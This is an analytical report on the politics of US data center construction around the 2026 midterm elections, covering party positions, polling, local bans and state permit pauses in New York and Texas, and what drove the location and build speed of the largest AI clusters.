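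Other Republicans want stronger action. Josh Hawley, the Missouri senator who helped stop federal support for the Grain Belt Express power line, joined Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal in February 2026 on a bill to require data centers to get their power from outside the public grid. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis has called for state limits. Thomas Massie and Marjorie Taylor Greene, who both fell out with Trump, have also been skeptical. Republican campaign staff were worried about the politics. Lundry reports that an August memo from the party's Senate campaign committee described data centers as an anchor around Husted's neck.

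These Republicans object for different reasons. Hawley's bill is about who pays for power, and a company that could afford its own gas plant could accept it. DeSantis has stressed the right of local governments to refuse data centers, and a company can't overcome a refusal by spending more.

Democrats mostly agree that the industry needs tighter rules, but disagree about whether to stop construction while they write those rules. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a national moratorium, and Hinojosa and Crowley campaigned on state versions. Shapiro, Spanberger and Sherrill want data centers to meet conditions, such as paying for grid upgrades. Martin Heinrich took the same approach in the Senate when he held out for mandatory transmission payments.

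Supporters of a pause argue that rules written after construction come too late, because a finished data center will run for decades. Those who prefer conditions reply that a pause gives up tax revenue and construction jobs and may simply send the project to another state. Unions whose members build data centers give Democrats a further reason to hesitate over a pause. In practice, conditions could have much the same effect as a pause if a state makes them so demanding that nobody builds.

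### Since the election

Crowley had campaigned for a moratorium, but two days after the vote he told the AP he was considering conditions on projects in Wisconsin, such as making developers disclose their water and energy use, requiring community support before a project goes ahead, and shielding ratepayers and taxpayers from the cost. Texas voters chose Clayton Tucker as agriculture commissioner, a post that no Democrat had won since 1986. He told the AP that he owed much of his victory to a promise to fight data centers, because ranchers feared for their water.

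OpenAI published a list of commitments to the communities where it builds and asked lawmakers for "clear rules for how the industry builds". Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, expected winning candidates who had promised moratoriums to try to enact them, and warned that communities would lose tax revenue as a result. Wall Street analysts also expected the Democratic victories to slow construction in some places, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026).

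Climate Power says a Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point lead on data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). In July, when Pew asked about AI in general, neither party had a meaningful lead. The two polls asked different questions, and Climate Power has a stake in the result, but Democrats may well have gained ground during the campaign.

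In Washington, the new permitting law gives both parties some of what they wanted, but the AP notes that Trump could still stall a federal crackdown on the industry.

### Will the issue sort by party?

Opinion on nearby data centers is less divided by party than opinion on climate change, the standard example of an issue on which a person's vote is a good guide to their views. In Pew's March survey, the parties were 56 points apart on whether the government was doing too little about climate change. In the polls above, the party gaps on a nearby data center range from 12 to 25 points.

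Megan Mullin, a professor of public policy at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Grist that she expects issues like data centers to divide voters along party lines once they attract wide attention, because "the forces of partisanship tend to overwhelm everything else". Alex Beauchamp of the group Food and Water Watch compares data centers to fracking, the extraction of gas from shale with high-pressure water. Many Republicans in New York opposed fracking before the state banned it in 2014. Gas companies and Republican officials then presented the opposition as an environmentalist attack on jobs, and only five states ban fracking today.

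Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin, said in late 2025 that data centers were too new an issue for clear partisan lines, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI data centers spur anger across the political spectrum*. He later called the backlash the fastest change in his 15 years of Wisconsin polling and said "data centers don't have a partisan friend", as quoted in Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University, thinks worry about energy prices crosses ideological lines.

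Fracking lowered gas prices and paid royalties to many rural landowners, so Republican politicians had voters who gained from it. The comparison with data centers is weak on this point, because data centers add to the demand for power and few people near one own a share in it. Trump has clearly signaled that Republicans should support the industry, which is how partisan sorting usually starts, but most Republican candidates have ignored the signal. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that a Washington Post analysis of candidates' online posts found Republicans more negative about data centers than Democrats.

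Still, there are signs of a growing partisan divide. In POLITICO's polling, opposition to a data center within three miles rose from 33% to 53% among Harris voters between January and July, but only from 26% to 33% among Trump voters, widening the gap from 7 points to 20. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) describes attitudes as increasingly polarized. Change Research found less movement. Republicans were 23 points more likely than Democrats to support national construction in December 2025, and roughly 26 points more likely in April.

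Republicans already lean toward building data centers somewhere and Democrats lean against it, so a national moratorium could easily become a party-line fight. Local opposition may remain bipartisan, with county boards in both Republican and Democratic areas continuing to refuse sites.

Three developments would show that sorting was under way. Republican opposition to a local site would fall between polls that ask the same question, not just rise more slowly than Democratic opposition. Republican legislators would vote together against restrictions in the sessions that begin in January 2027, especially in states that Democrats have just won. Republican candidates would start to defend the industry in their ads. It would be evidence against sorting if Republicans attacked new Democratic governors for approving too many data centers, as Crowley's opponent tried to do before the election.

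A community's racial makeup and power may matter more than its party in determining where data centers go. Vasundhara Kaul of Purdue University found that counties with larger non-white populations tend to have more data centers, even after accounting for population, available land and state tax policy. In the discussion *Data center expansion and the AI backlash* (Grossmann 2026), she and her co-author Daniel Schiff warn that powerful communities tend to push harms onto those less able to object. If so, the same level of opposition could stop a project in one county but not in a less powerful one.

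## Local bans and state pauses

Opposition stops a data center only where officials or voters have the legal power to refuse it and use that power in time. Most of this power is local. By October 2026, local governments had adopted 603 restrictions on data centers, 534 of them that year, according to *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026). New York, under a Democratic governor, and Texas, under a Republican one, also halted some approvals that summer.

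### The legal tools

Zoning rules divide land into districts and list what owners may build in each. A developer who has bought farmland usually has to ask the county board or city council to rezone it for industry. After a hearing, the board or council votes and can refuse or attach conditions on noise, water or distance from homes. A local government without zoning can't refuse a project this way. Texas counties generally have no power to zone, and voters in Adams County, Ohio, adopted zoning for some unincorporated areas only in November 2026.

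A local moratorium stops officials from accepting or deciding applications for a few months while they write permanent rules. Courts tend to accept moratoria because they are temporary. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. A permanent ban is easier to challenge in some states. Pennsylvania's courts, for example, expect each municipality to allow every lawful use of land somewhere within its borders.

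New rules rarely affect a project that already has its permits, because the developer generally keeps the right to build under the rules in force when it got them. Councils often exempt pending applications too. In March 2026, Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more for 180 days but let two projects already in permitting go ahead. Independence, Missouri, exempted a project by the cloud company Nebius that the city was already reviewing.

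In some places, residents can collect signatures to put a proposed ban or a council's decision on the ballot, and councils can ask voters for non-binding advice. In June 2026, early results in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, suggested that voters would easily pass a permanent ban on data centers (Baustin (2026), in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*).

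Withdrawing a tax break makes a site more expensive but doesn't ban it. According to RCBizJournal, Governor Hochul of New York has discussed ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which would require a new law. The extra tax would equal only about two months of revenue for a cluster that rents out its computing power.

State legislatures can also take these powers away from local governments (preemption). A 2025 law in Republican-run West Virginia bars cities and counties from applying their zoning, noise and lighting rules to large data centers that the state has certified. Michigan Democrats did something similar for clean energy in 2023, with a law that lets the state utility commission approve large wind and solar farms where local rules would block them. Overriding local rules for data centers will probably become harder now that most voters in both parties oppose having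 one nearby.

### Where and when local governments act

Miklian, a researcher at the University of Oslo, compiled a list of 2,191 data center projects and matched it to the 603 restrictions. The data cover every US county from January 2017 to October 2026. The restrictions come from 445 counties and from cities and towns within them. Of those counties, 256 had no recorded project. Another 147 had one by the month of their first restriction, nine got their first project later, and the dates for the other 33 are unclear.

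Most counties therefore acted before they had a project to stop. Some may have been responding to a project that never became public, because developers often choose sites and negotiate in secret. Others were probably copying their neighbors. In Iowa, the Waterloo city council paused new applications seven weeks after public radio reported a similar pause in Linn County. Residents had pressed for Waterloo's pause after learning that the city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar.

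Some of the 603 restrictions are in counties where no company has yet chosen to build, so the total overstates how much construction they have affected. Of the counties with a recorded project, 27% adopted a restriction, compared with 10% of those without one. A typical county has about a 0.1% chance of adopting its first restriction in a given month. That monthly chance rose by about 1.8 percentage points in the first six months after a project was announced, and by about 0.4 points in the next six.

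Residents often have little time to react. In 15 counties where local reporters gave the date of an upcoming hearing or vote, the median notice was 12 days. By the month a project was announced, journalists had covered it in 60% of counties with at least three local news outlets and 40% of counties with fewer. But over the following five months, counties with coverage adopted restrictions at nearly the same rate (11 of 82) as counties without it (10 of 82).

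Miklian also concludes that restrictions spread between neighboring counties, but the evidence is weak. His estimate for neighbors that share an opposition group rests on five adoptions, and its margin of error includes zero.

### Do early restrictions stop construction?

Construction had started on 18 of the 110 projects (16%) whose county came under a restriction within six months of the announcement. Among the other 788 projects with known announcement dates, it had started on 370 (47%). Most of this 31-point gap comes from timing, so it is not strong evidence that quick restrictions work. Because most restrictions are recent, 86 of the 110 projects were announced in 2026. A project announced that August had two months to break ground before the count ended, while many of the other 788 had years.

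Miklian therefore compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their reported size. Projects under early restrictions were 7.9 percentage points less likely to have started, with a 95% interval from 16.8 points less likely to 2.0 points more likely. The data are consistent with a substantial effect or none. Only 15 projects under early restrictions had been followed for 12 months, so it will take at least another year to find out whether there is an effect.

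Cancellations don't show the effect of restrictions any more clearly. Developers canceled 24 of the 110 projects (22%), compared with 71 of the other 788 (9%). But ten of the 24 cancellations came before the restriction, six came in the same month, and only eight clearly came after it. Some developers had probably run out of money or failed to get a grid connection.

Miklian's method of matching projects to restrictions probably understates the effect of restrictions that apply to a project. He counts a project as restricted if any local government in its county adopted a restriction, but a city's ordinance applies only inside the city. Of the 175 matches between projects and restrictions, 80 involve a city and only 39 a county government. He also counts the Nebius project in Independence as restricted, although the city exempted it. Leaving it out raises the estimated effect from 7.9 to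 8.8 points, and the interval still includes zero.

Miklian's most surprising result was that construction started most often where residents had organized opposition before the vote. He had expected it to start least often there.

| Projects under an early restriction | Number | Construction started | Difference from other projects after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition recorded before the restriction | 71 | 17 (24%) | 1.4 points less likely |
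| No opposition recorded before the restriction | 39 | 1 (3%) | 20.2 points less likely |

The two groups differ by 18.8 points, with an interval of 6.7 to 31.1, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something definite to oppose, but it also exempts the project from a moratorium that covers only new applications. In that case, protest and construction occur together because both follow once a project is advanced. Officials who act before anyone protests may be able to stop a project while it is still only a plan.

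This is plausible, but the records behind it are weak. "No opposition recorded" may mean only that nobody reported it. When language models checked 100 entries in one of the four sources on opposition, the evidence fully supported the named group in only seven and partly supported it in ten. Construction records are also incomplete, and because only one start was recorded among 39 projects, a few missed groundbreakings would shrink the gap considerably. The result is a poor reason to tell residents not to organize, but it does suggest that acting before an application arrives matters more than how loudly people protest afterward.

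### The November ballot questions

On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers on all 42 local ballot questions in Miklian's study. The questions came from 39 jurisdictions in eight states, and 32 were binding. The restrictive side won 60% to 88% of the vote, with a median of 77%.

Miklian could match 38 of these jurisdictions to 2024 election results, and 29 of them had voted for Donald Trump. In Trenton, Ohio, where Trump won 77% of the two-party vote, 80% of voters chose the restrictive side, as did 82% in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 65%. The places are not representative of the country, because a question reaches the ballot only where people already care about it, and half of the votes were held in Ohio. Still, the margins make it hard to believe that Republicans will tolerate a data center once they are asked about a real one.

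Press reports gave different totals for the same election. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election reference site Ballotpedia, counted 40 of 41 questions on which voters favored limits. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for several kinds of development, including data centers. Harwood is probably missing from Miklian's list because he counted only questions specifically about data centers. On net, his list has one more binding restriction and one more advisory vote than Ballotpedia's.

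Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026), writing for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, reported in *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* that 44 of 47 measures passed. The same article also says all but one of the 47 passed, with eight still being counted. The 47 may be Ballotpedia's 41 plus six local votes held earlier in 2026, all of which also favored limits. In that case, the three measures not reported as passed would mostly be unfinished counts.

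Some reports also misdescribed the votes. *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026) reported that voters approved 40 of 41 restrictions. By Ballotpedia's count, voters approved 27 measures against data centers and defeated 13 that favored them. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, for instance, rejected four requests to rezone residential land for industry. The 27 approved measures include 17 full or partial bans but only three moratoria, all in Maine and lasting six months.

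The rest set conditions or expressed an opinion. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, requires one if a data center on a former car factory site would cost more than $450 million. A 15-megawatt AI site would reach that limit at $30 billion per gigawatt, which Epoch AI gives as a typical cost. Perry, Ohio, makes developers of very large data centers offer financial guarantees before they can receive certain tax breaks. More votes were due in December in Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota.

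### New York's pause

New York became the first state to halt data center permits statewide when Governor Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026. *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), by the law firm Foley, explains that the order stops the state's Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing discretionary environmental permits for any data center able to use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes a single study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects that to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

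The order leaves out several kinds of project:

- applications that the environmental department had accepted as complete before July 14
- data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research, including quantum computing
- permits from local governments

The exception for local permits matters little to a large AI site, which nearly always needs a state air permit for its backup generators.

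Hochul chose an executive order although the legislature had already passed a bill. The Responsible Data Center Development Act passed the Senate 44–16 and the Assembly 102–39 on June 4 (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). It would pause permits for one year for sites of 20 megawatts or more, create separate electricity and water rates for data centers, and require public hearings. A member of Hochul's staff said the bill was complicated and the order was the fastest way to act. In early September the bill was still awaiting her decision (Hughes 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). A governor can withdraw an executive order at any time, so the industry has more reason to negotiate with Hochul than it would under a law.

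The effects so far are modest. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted development at $10 billion, which would buy about a third of a gigawatt at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt. As of May, companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid, but many such projects are never built. In September, Hochul added transparency, safety and incident reporting requirements for data center developers and operators (Hallum, *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*, 2026).

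The industry worried more that other states would follow New York's example. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said that if a state that large could pause permits, developers had to assume any state could (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*).

### Texas halts grid connections

Three weeks later, on August 3, the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, similarly ordered the state's utility regulator and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center seeking a grid connection and to approve no more until they had finished. *Abbott Orders Comprehensive Data Center Audit Amid Surge in Texas Grid Requests* (Burney, 2026) reports that Abbott's stated reason was that some companies had failed to answer a state survey of their water and power use. Companies that don't comply with state requirements are to be denied a connection. Abbott had once promoted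 Texas as the center of AI development, but in June 2026 he had told both bodies to keep the cost of data center infrastructure off household bills and had promised to work with legislators on the industry's use of power and water.

ERCOT was considering requests for about 474 gigawatts, roughly 90% of it for data centers. That is more than five times Texas's record peak demand and about 16 times the capacity of all the AI data centers in the world at the end of 2025, so most of these projects will never be built. The audit covers up to 300 projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*), and it could speed up the serious ones if it removes duplicates and speculative requests. ERCOT had already planned to check some of the projects, and Abbott's order changed the schedule and added requirements.

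| | New York | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Executive order | Governor's letter to regulators |
| What stops | State environmental permits | Approvals to connect to the main grid |
| Size covered | 50 megawatts or more | Data centers seeking a connection |
| When it ends | After a statewide environmental study, expected around mid-2027 | After the audit |
| Main way around it | Build in another state | Generate power on site |

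A stricter moratorium may replace the Texas halt. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January 2027, has promised one that would last until the legislature passes protections for residents. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that her conditions include licensed union labor and no secrecy agreements, and that Texas accounts for about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction. Her powers will be limited. Utility commissioners serve staggered six-year terms, so most will at first be Abbott's appointees. Democrats won the Texas House, but Republicans still control the Senate, so any new law would need votes from both parties.

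### Other states

No other state appears to have enacted a pause in the month after the election, and most legislatures don't meet again until January. Long and Webb reported that legislators in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills before the election, and that only the bills in Maine and New York had reached a governor. Both states had Democratic legislatures and governors, but neither governor had signed by mid-July. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a pause that would have lasted until November 2027, according to MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates*.

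Democrats will control at least 50 of the country's 99 state legislative chambers in 2027, and several of the new governors have supported a moratorium. But some of these governors may prefer to set conditions instead once they have to answer for lost construction jobs. Wisconsin's David Crowley already seems to prefer conditions.

### Which rules reach a gigawatt site

The size limits in these rules are all far below a gigawatt, so a large training cluster exceeds every one of them. The Ohio cities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers above 25 megawatts, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Birmingham's limit is 20 megawatts and New York's is 50. These limits let a hospital or a small business keep its own servers. Whether a rule affects a large cluster depends on the territory and the approvals the rule covers.

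City bans mostly stop smaller data centers. A gigawatt campus needs hundreds of acres, plus room for substations and often a power plant, and few cities have that much empty land. The bans most hurt companies serving local customers who need quick responses. Developers of training sites can usually look just outside the city limits, unless the county or township has also restricted data centers.

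County rules matter more because they cover the rural land that AI cluster developers want. But a company turned away by one county has other sites to choose from, so these rules won't reduce the total amount built unless many counties refuse at once. Only about one in seven counties (445) has some restriction.

New York's order and the Texas halt are the rules most likely to affect gigawatt sites, because a developer can't avoid them by moving a few miles. New York's order blocks almost all large sites in the state. The Texas halt has a large gap, because a cluster that runs on its own gas plant needs an air permit but no approval to join the grid. A halt to connections could push more developers toward on-site gas, which would expose neighbors to more pollution than grid power would. Hinojosa's moratorium would close this gap only if it also covered air permits.

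The cost of a pause depends on what else the developer is waiting for. A 180-day delay costs a gigawatt cluster $5–6 billion in rental revenue if land approval is all the developer still needs. If the developer must also wait until 2031 for turbines or a power line, the same delay may cost almost nothing.

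## Where the largest US clusters were built, and how fast

Sites already running or nearly built show what developers have had to wait for. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements. The table lists the five largest, all in the United States, plus Mount Pleasant and Richland Parish, which are planned to be larger than any site running today. The figures are for IT power, the electricity the computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads.

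The table measures build time from land clearing to the first building in operation, because announcements can come well after work begins. President Trump announced Stargate in January 2025, eight months after workers began clearing land in Abilene. Epoch AI often has to assume that a building opens five months after its roof is finished, so a gap of two or three months between sites is weak evidence that one was built faster.

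| Site (owner) | IT power now (MW) | Planned (MW) | Main power source | Months to first operation | Governor's party at the start | County's 2024 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, Tennessee: Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 1,246 | 1,531 | On-site gas | 8 | Republican | Harris |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 1,925 | Grid | 16 | Republican | Nearly even |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 824 | On-site gas and grid | 16 | Republican | Trump |
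| New Albany, Ohio (Meta) | 676 | 1,022 | Grid and on-site gas | 41 | Republican | Trump |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | 636 | 636 | Grid | 30 | Republican | Trump |
| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 369 | 2,263 | Grid | 33 | Democratic | Trump |
| Richland Parish, Louisiana (Meta) | 0 | 2,064 | Gas plants the utility is building | 48 (expected) | Republican | Trump |

About 80% of the power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, so Abilene could be larger than New Carlisle. Plans also change quickly. Epoch AI raised its figure for Richland Parish from 1,632 to 2,064 megawatts within three weeks in November 2026, while Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* gives 5 gigawatts. New Albany's 41 months overstate how long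 an AI cluster takes to build, because Meta began the site as a conventional data center and converted it for AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

### Does party control predict location or speed?

Six of the seven sites are in states that had a Republican governor when work began. This is weak evidence of a preference for Republican-governed states, because Republicans governed 27 of the 50 states in 2024 and 2025. If states had been chosen at random, six or more of the seven sites would have been in Republican-governed states about 9% of the time. The 95% interval for the true Republican share runs from 42% to over 99%, which is compatible with no preference. The county votes are even weaker evidence, since Trump won about 85% of US counties in 2024 but only five of the seven counties with these sites.

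A longer list gives a similar result. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, used a commercial dataset of 5,105 existing and announced data centers to rank states by the capacity they would have in 2030, though many of the announced projects will never be built. The top ten are Texas, Virginia, Georgia, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Utah, Wisconsin, Arizona, Alabama and Indiana. In March 2026, when the dataset ends, six of them had Republican governors, about the same share as nationally. Trump carried nine of the ten in 2024, more than chance would suggest, but four of those nine had voted for Joe Biden in 2020.

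The governor's party is no better a predictor of speed. The sites in Republican-governed states took 8 to 48 months, and the one site in a Democratic-governed state, Wisconsin, falls in the middle. The fairest comparison is between Microsoft's sites in Georgia and Wisconsin, which share a design called Fairwater. Developers began clearing land in Georgia in April 2023 and in Wisconsin three months later. The Georgia site opened after 30 months and the Wisconsin site after 33. Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin* gave early 2026 as the target for the Wisconsin site, which opened that April.

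Microsoft could build in both states. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the company spread its Fairwater sites, which are about 700 miles apart, over several regions to get enough power. A developer that can link distant sites depends less on any one governor.

### Spare grid capacity

Available power explains much more of the difference in speed. New Carlisle runs on grid power and passed a gigawatt in March 2026, when it had five times Abilene's capacity, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe built gas turbines to avoid waiting for the utility. It finished the first two buildings in record time, but the next ones fell behind schedule, and problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter.

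On-site power was also expensive. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips, compared with the $9–11 billion that Cleanview considers typical for a building alone. The extra $9 billion or so equals about ten months of rental revenue for a gigawatt cluster, so the turbines would have to bring the opening forward by about that long to pay for themselves, or somewhat less counting the grid power Crusoe didn't have to buy.

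In New Albany, Ohio, the grid was full and the state's largest utility had stopped accepting data center requests, so Meta hired the pipeline company Williams to build gas plants beside its campus. Meta also put up weatherproof tents to house its chips sooner than it could in ordinary buildings, and the tents went up faster than the plants. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes infrared drone video from August 2026 in which four of six tents at the southern end were giving off heat while the plant next to them ran at about 69% of its capacity. Six other tents looked finished that month, but Epoch AI expects them to wait until 2028 for a third plant.

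The wait may be even longer at Meta's site in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Three buildings there were complete by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, but the first gas plants that the utility Entergy is building for the site aren't due until the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that the buildings will open only when the plants do. Entergy might supply some power earlier from its existing plants, so the resulting 48-month estimate could be too pessimistic. Power is holding up the site even though it is in a Republican-governed state with no clean electricity standard.

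### Gas pipelines and single-owner utilities

Access to gas matters a great deal for the sites that generate their own power, but it can't be a general requirement, because three of the seven sites run on the grid. Crusoe's turbines at Abilene can produce about 1,180 megawatts, according to Cleanview, and they may become backup once the grid connection reaches full size.

Whether a site generates its own power depends largely on how its state organizes the electricity industry. In Indiana, Georgia, Wisconsin and Louisiana, a single regulated utility owns both the power plants and the lines in its territory, so it can promise a data center power and build whatever is missing. Utilities supply the power at all four sites in those states. Texas and Ohio separated the two businesses decades ago, so the local lines company there generally couldn't build a plant for a customer. Memphis has a city-owned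 utility that buys its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority. Developers installed gas turbines at all three sites in Texas, Ohio and Memphis.

Utility ownership therefore matches the power source in all seven cases, a better fit than the governor's party has with anything. But it is easy to find a perfect match in seven cases after looking at them, and this one does not explain speed, since the four single-owner sites took 16, 30, 33 and (if Epoch AI is right) 48 months.

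### Land and existing buildings

Land costs too little to determine where a cluster is built. The Richland Parish site covers 2,250 acres, which at $10,000 an acre would cost $22.5 million, about 0.03% of the $78 billion Epoch AI expects the cluster to cost. Single large plots with few neighbors are scarce, however. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues found that planned data centers are going into census tracts with about one-fifth the population density of tracts without one.

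Using an existing building can save more time than cheap land. For its first Memphis cluster, xAI filled a closed appliance factory with 100,000 chips in 122 days, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Colossus 2 took eight months, probably in large part because it also started from an existing building and because xAI ran turbines without air permits. But a prepared site does not guarantee speed. Wisconsin had assembled the land at Mount Pleasant years earlier for a Foxconn electronics factory, and Microsoft's first building there still took almost three years.

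### Tax exemptions

All seven states offer tax breaks to data centers, but so do most others. Wincele (2026) counts at least 37 states that do in *Identifying Priority States for Data Center Regulation*, a brief for the climate policy group Climate XChange. Seven sites placed at random would all be in such states about 12% of the time. Tax breaks may still matter when a company chooses between two similar places, though a company's plans can also lead a state to pass a tax break. Louisiana passed its exemption in 2024, a few months before Meta announced its site.

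The exemption explains little about where within a state a company builds. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* points out that Meta and Google have campuses on opposite sides of the same road in New Albany, with the same exemption and the same utility rules.

### Light permitting

If party control affects where and how fast clusters are built, it most likely does so through permitting, because Republican-run states tend to approve gas plants quickly. In August 2024 Crusoe applied for a permit to build a 360-megawatt gas plant at Abilene, and Texas approved it six days later. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that xAI may have put its turbines across the state line in Mississippi to get them approved faster.

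Cleanview contrasts this with New Jersey, which has a Democratic governor. The cloud company Nebius is building a data center there for Microsoft, and its partner needs an air permit for 400 megawatts of engines made for cruise ships. Opponents have repeatedly blocked the permit. If the plant can't qualify for the simpler permit, approval could take years.

These cases suggest that a lenient air agency can speed up a cluster that generates its own power. They may not be typical, because they come from an article about delays, published by a firm that sells data on such projects. The air agency in Democratic-led Shelby County also let xAI run turbines. For a site that runs on grid power, the permit for backup generators is seldom the slowest step.

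### Comparing sites with and without a clean electricity law

OpenAI's Stargate sites can be compared more closely, because the company rented several similar clusters in different states within a few months. The table uses Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), which gives power for the whole facility. Oracle will own the chips at all four sites.

| Site | Strict clean electricity law? | Planned size (GW) | Power source | Construction began | Expected completion |
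|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Yes, zero-carbon by 2045 | 2.2 | On-site gas | Late 2025 | Late 2028 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | No | 2.0 | On-site gas | Mid-2025 | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Yes, 100% clean by 2040 | 1.4 | Grid | Late 2025 | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | No | 1.3 | Grid | Early 2026 | Late 2028 |

New Mexico and Texas are the better pair for showing what causes delays. By April 2026, the Texas developer was roofing its first building while the New Mexico site was still at the foundation stage, a wider gap than their starting dates would suggest. In March, New Mexico's Land Office, which manages state-owned land, blocked a pipeline that would have brought gas to the site. Environmental groups then asked FERC, which regulates interstate pipelines, to allow more time for public comment. Cleanview thinks this could delay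 the project by years. The Texas site also needs gas, for more than 670 engines, but no comparable obstacle is known there.

The clean electricity law did not cause the delay in New Mexico, because such laws bind utilities. Wincele notes that data centers that bring their own power can sidestep state clean energy targets. The pipeline was exposed to politics because it had to cross state land. A pipeline to a gas-powered site in Texas has much less public land to cross.

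Michigan and Wisconsin are a better test of the law itself, because utilities supply both sites. The delay in Michigan came from the township board, which refused to rezone the farmland in September 2025. The developer sued, and the township settled within weeks. Construction in Michigan still began slightly earlier than in Wisconsin. Michigan's law probably didn't slow the project, because it has an exception for capacity shortages much like Virginia's. Wisconsin has no such law, but its site is supposed to get 70% of its power from solar, wind and batteries.

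The matching completion dates are weaker evidence than they look, because five of the seven Stargate sites share the same date, which is probably a common deadline and not a separate forecast for each site. None of the four had opened by April, and a law with a 2040 deadline would affect a cluster that opens in 2028 late in its life. The pairs can show what has gone wrong so far, but not whether the laws will raise costs later.

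### What studies say about climate policy and location

The nearest studies don't estimate how a state's climate or energy policy affects where data centers go. Wincele comes closest, writing that climate policy "does not seem to be a driving force" in siting decisions and pointing instead to infrastructure, reliable power and tax breaks. But in her figures, only four of the 15 states with the most planned capacity (Virginia, Nevada, Illinois and Minnesota) require 100% clean energy by 2050 or sooner, while almost half of all states had some kind of zero-carbon target. The definitions differ, but climate policies seem to be scarcer where data centers are growing fastest. Wincele thinks other advantages explain the overlap, which is plausible, but the brief doesn't test this, and an advocacy group for climate policy has a reason to prefer that explanation.

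In *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, Ma (2026) studied the link between data centers and power plants in US counties from 2010 to 2024. A county whose data center floor area grew 2.7-fold added about 3 megawatts more generating capacity than otherwise expected, or 2 megawatts after Ma trimmed extreme values. The result was similar when Ma compared new plants with the previous year's data centers. Ma concludes that this effectively rules out existing power supply as the main reason companies choose a site.

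That goes too far, because electricity crosses county lines and a data center can use spare capacity from a plant two counties away. Companies also announce sites years before they open, so a one-year lag can't separate a plant built for a data center from a data center attracted by a planned plant. The data also end before nearly all the sites in the first table opened.

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues describe where data centers go but don't estimate why. They attribute about 97% of the projected increase in emissions from 2024 to 2030 to growth in the amount of power, and only 3% to changes in location. They found no tendency for data centers to go into census tracts with more non-white residents, whereas Kaul's study found such a tendency among counties. Both can be right, since the data centers in a diverse county may be in its least diverse tracts.

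### Projects that were cancelled or moved

Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has begun and the site has a good chance of being finished. Its data leaves out projects that a county refused or a utility couldn't serve, so the seven sites don't show how many places developers tried first.

*The Infrastructure Equation* (2026) cites a Data Center Watch estimate that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025. At $30 billion per gigawatt, that would be about 3 gigawatts. The capacity lost is surely smaller, because the estimate relies on announced sums and counts a delay the same as a cancellation.

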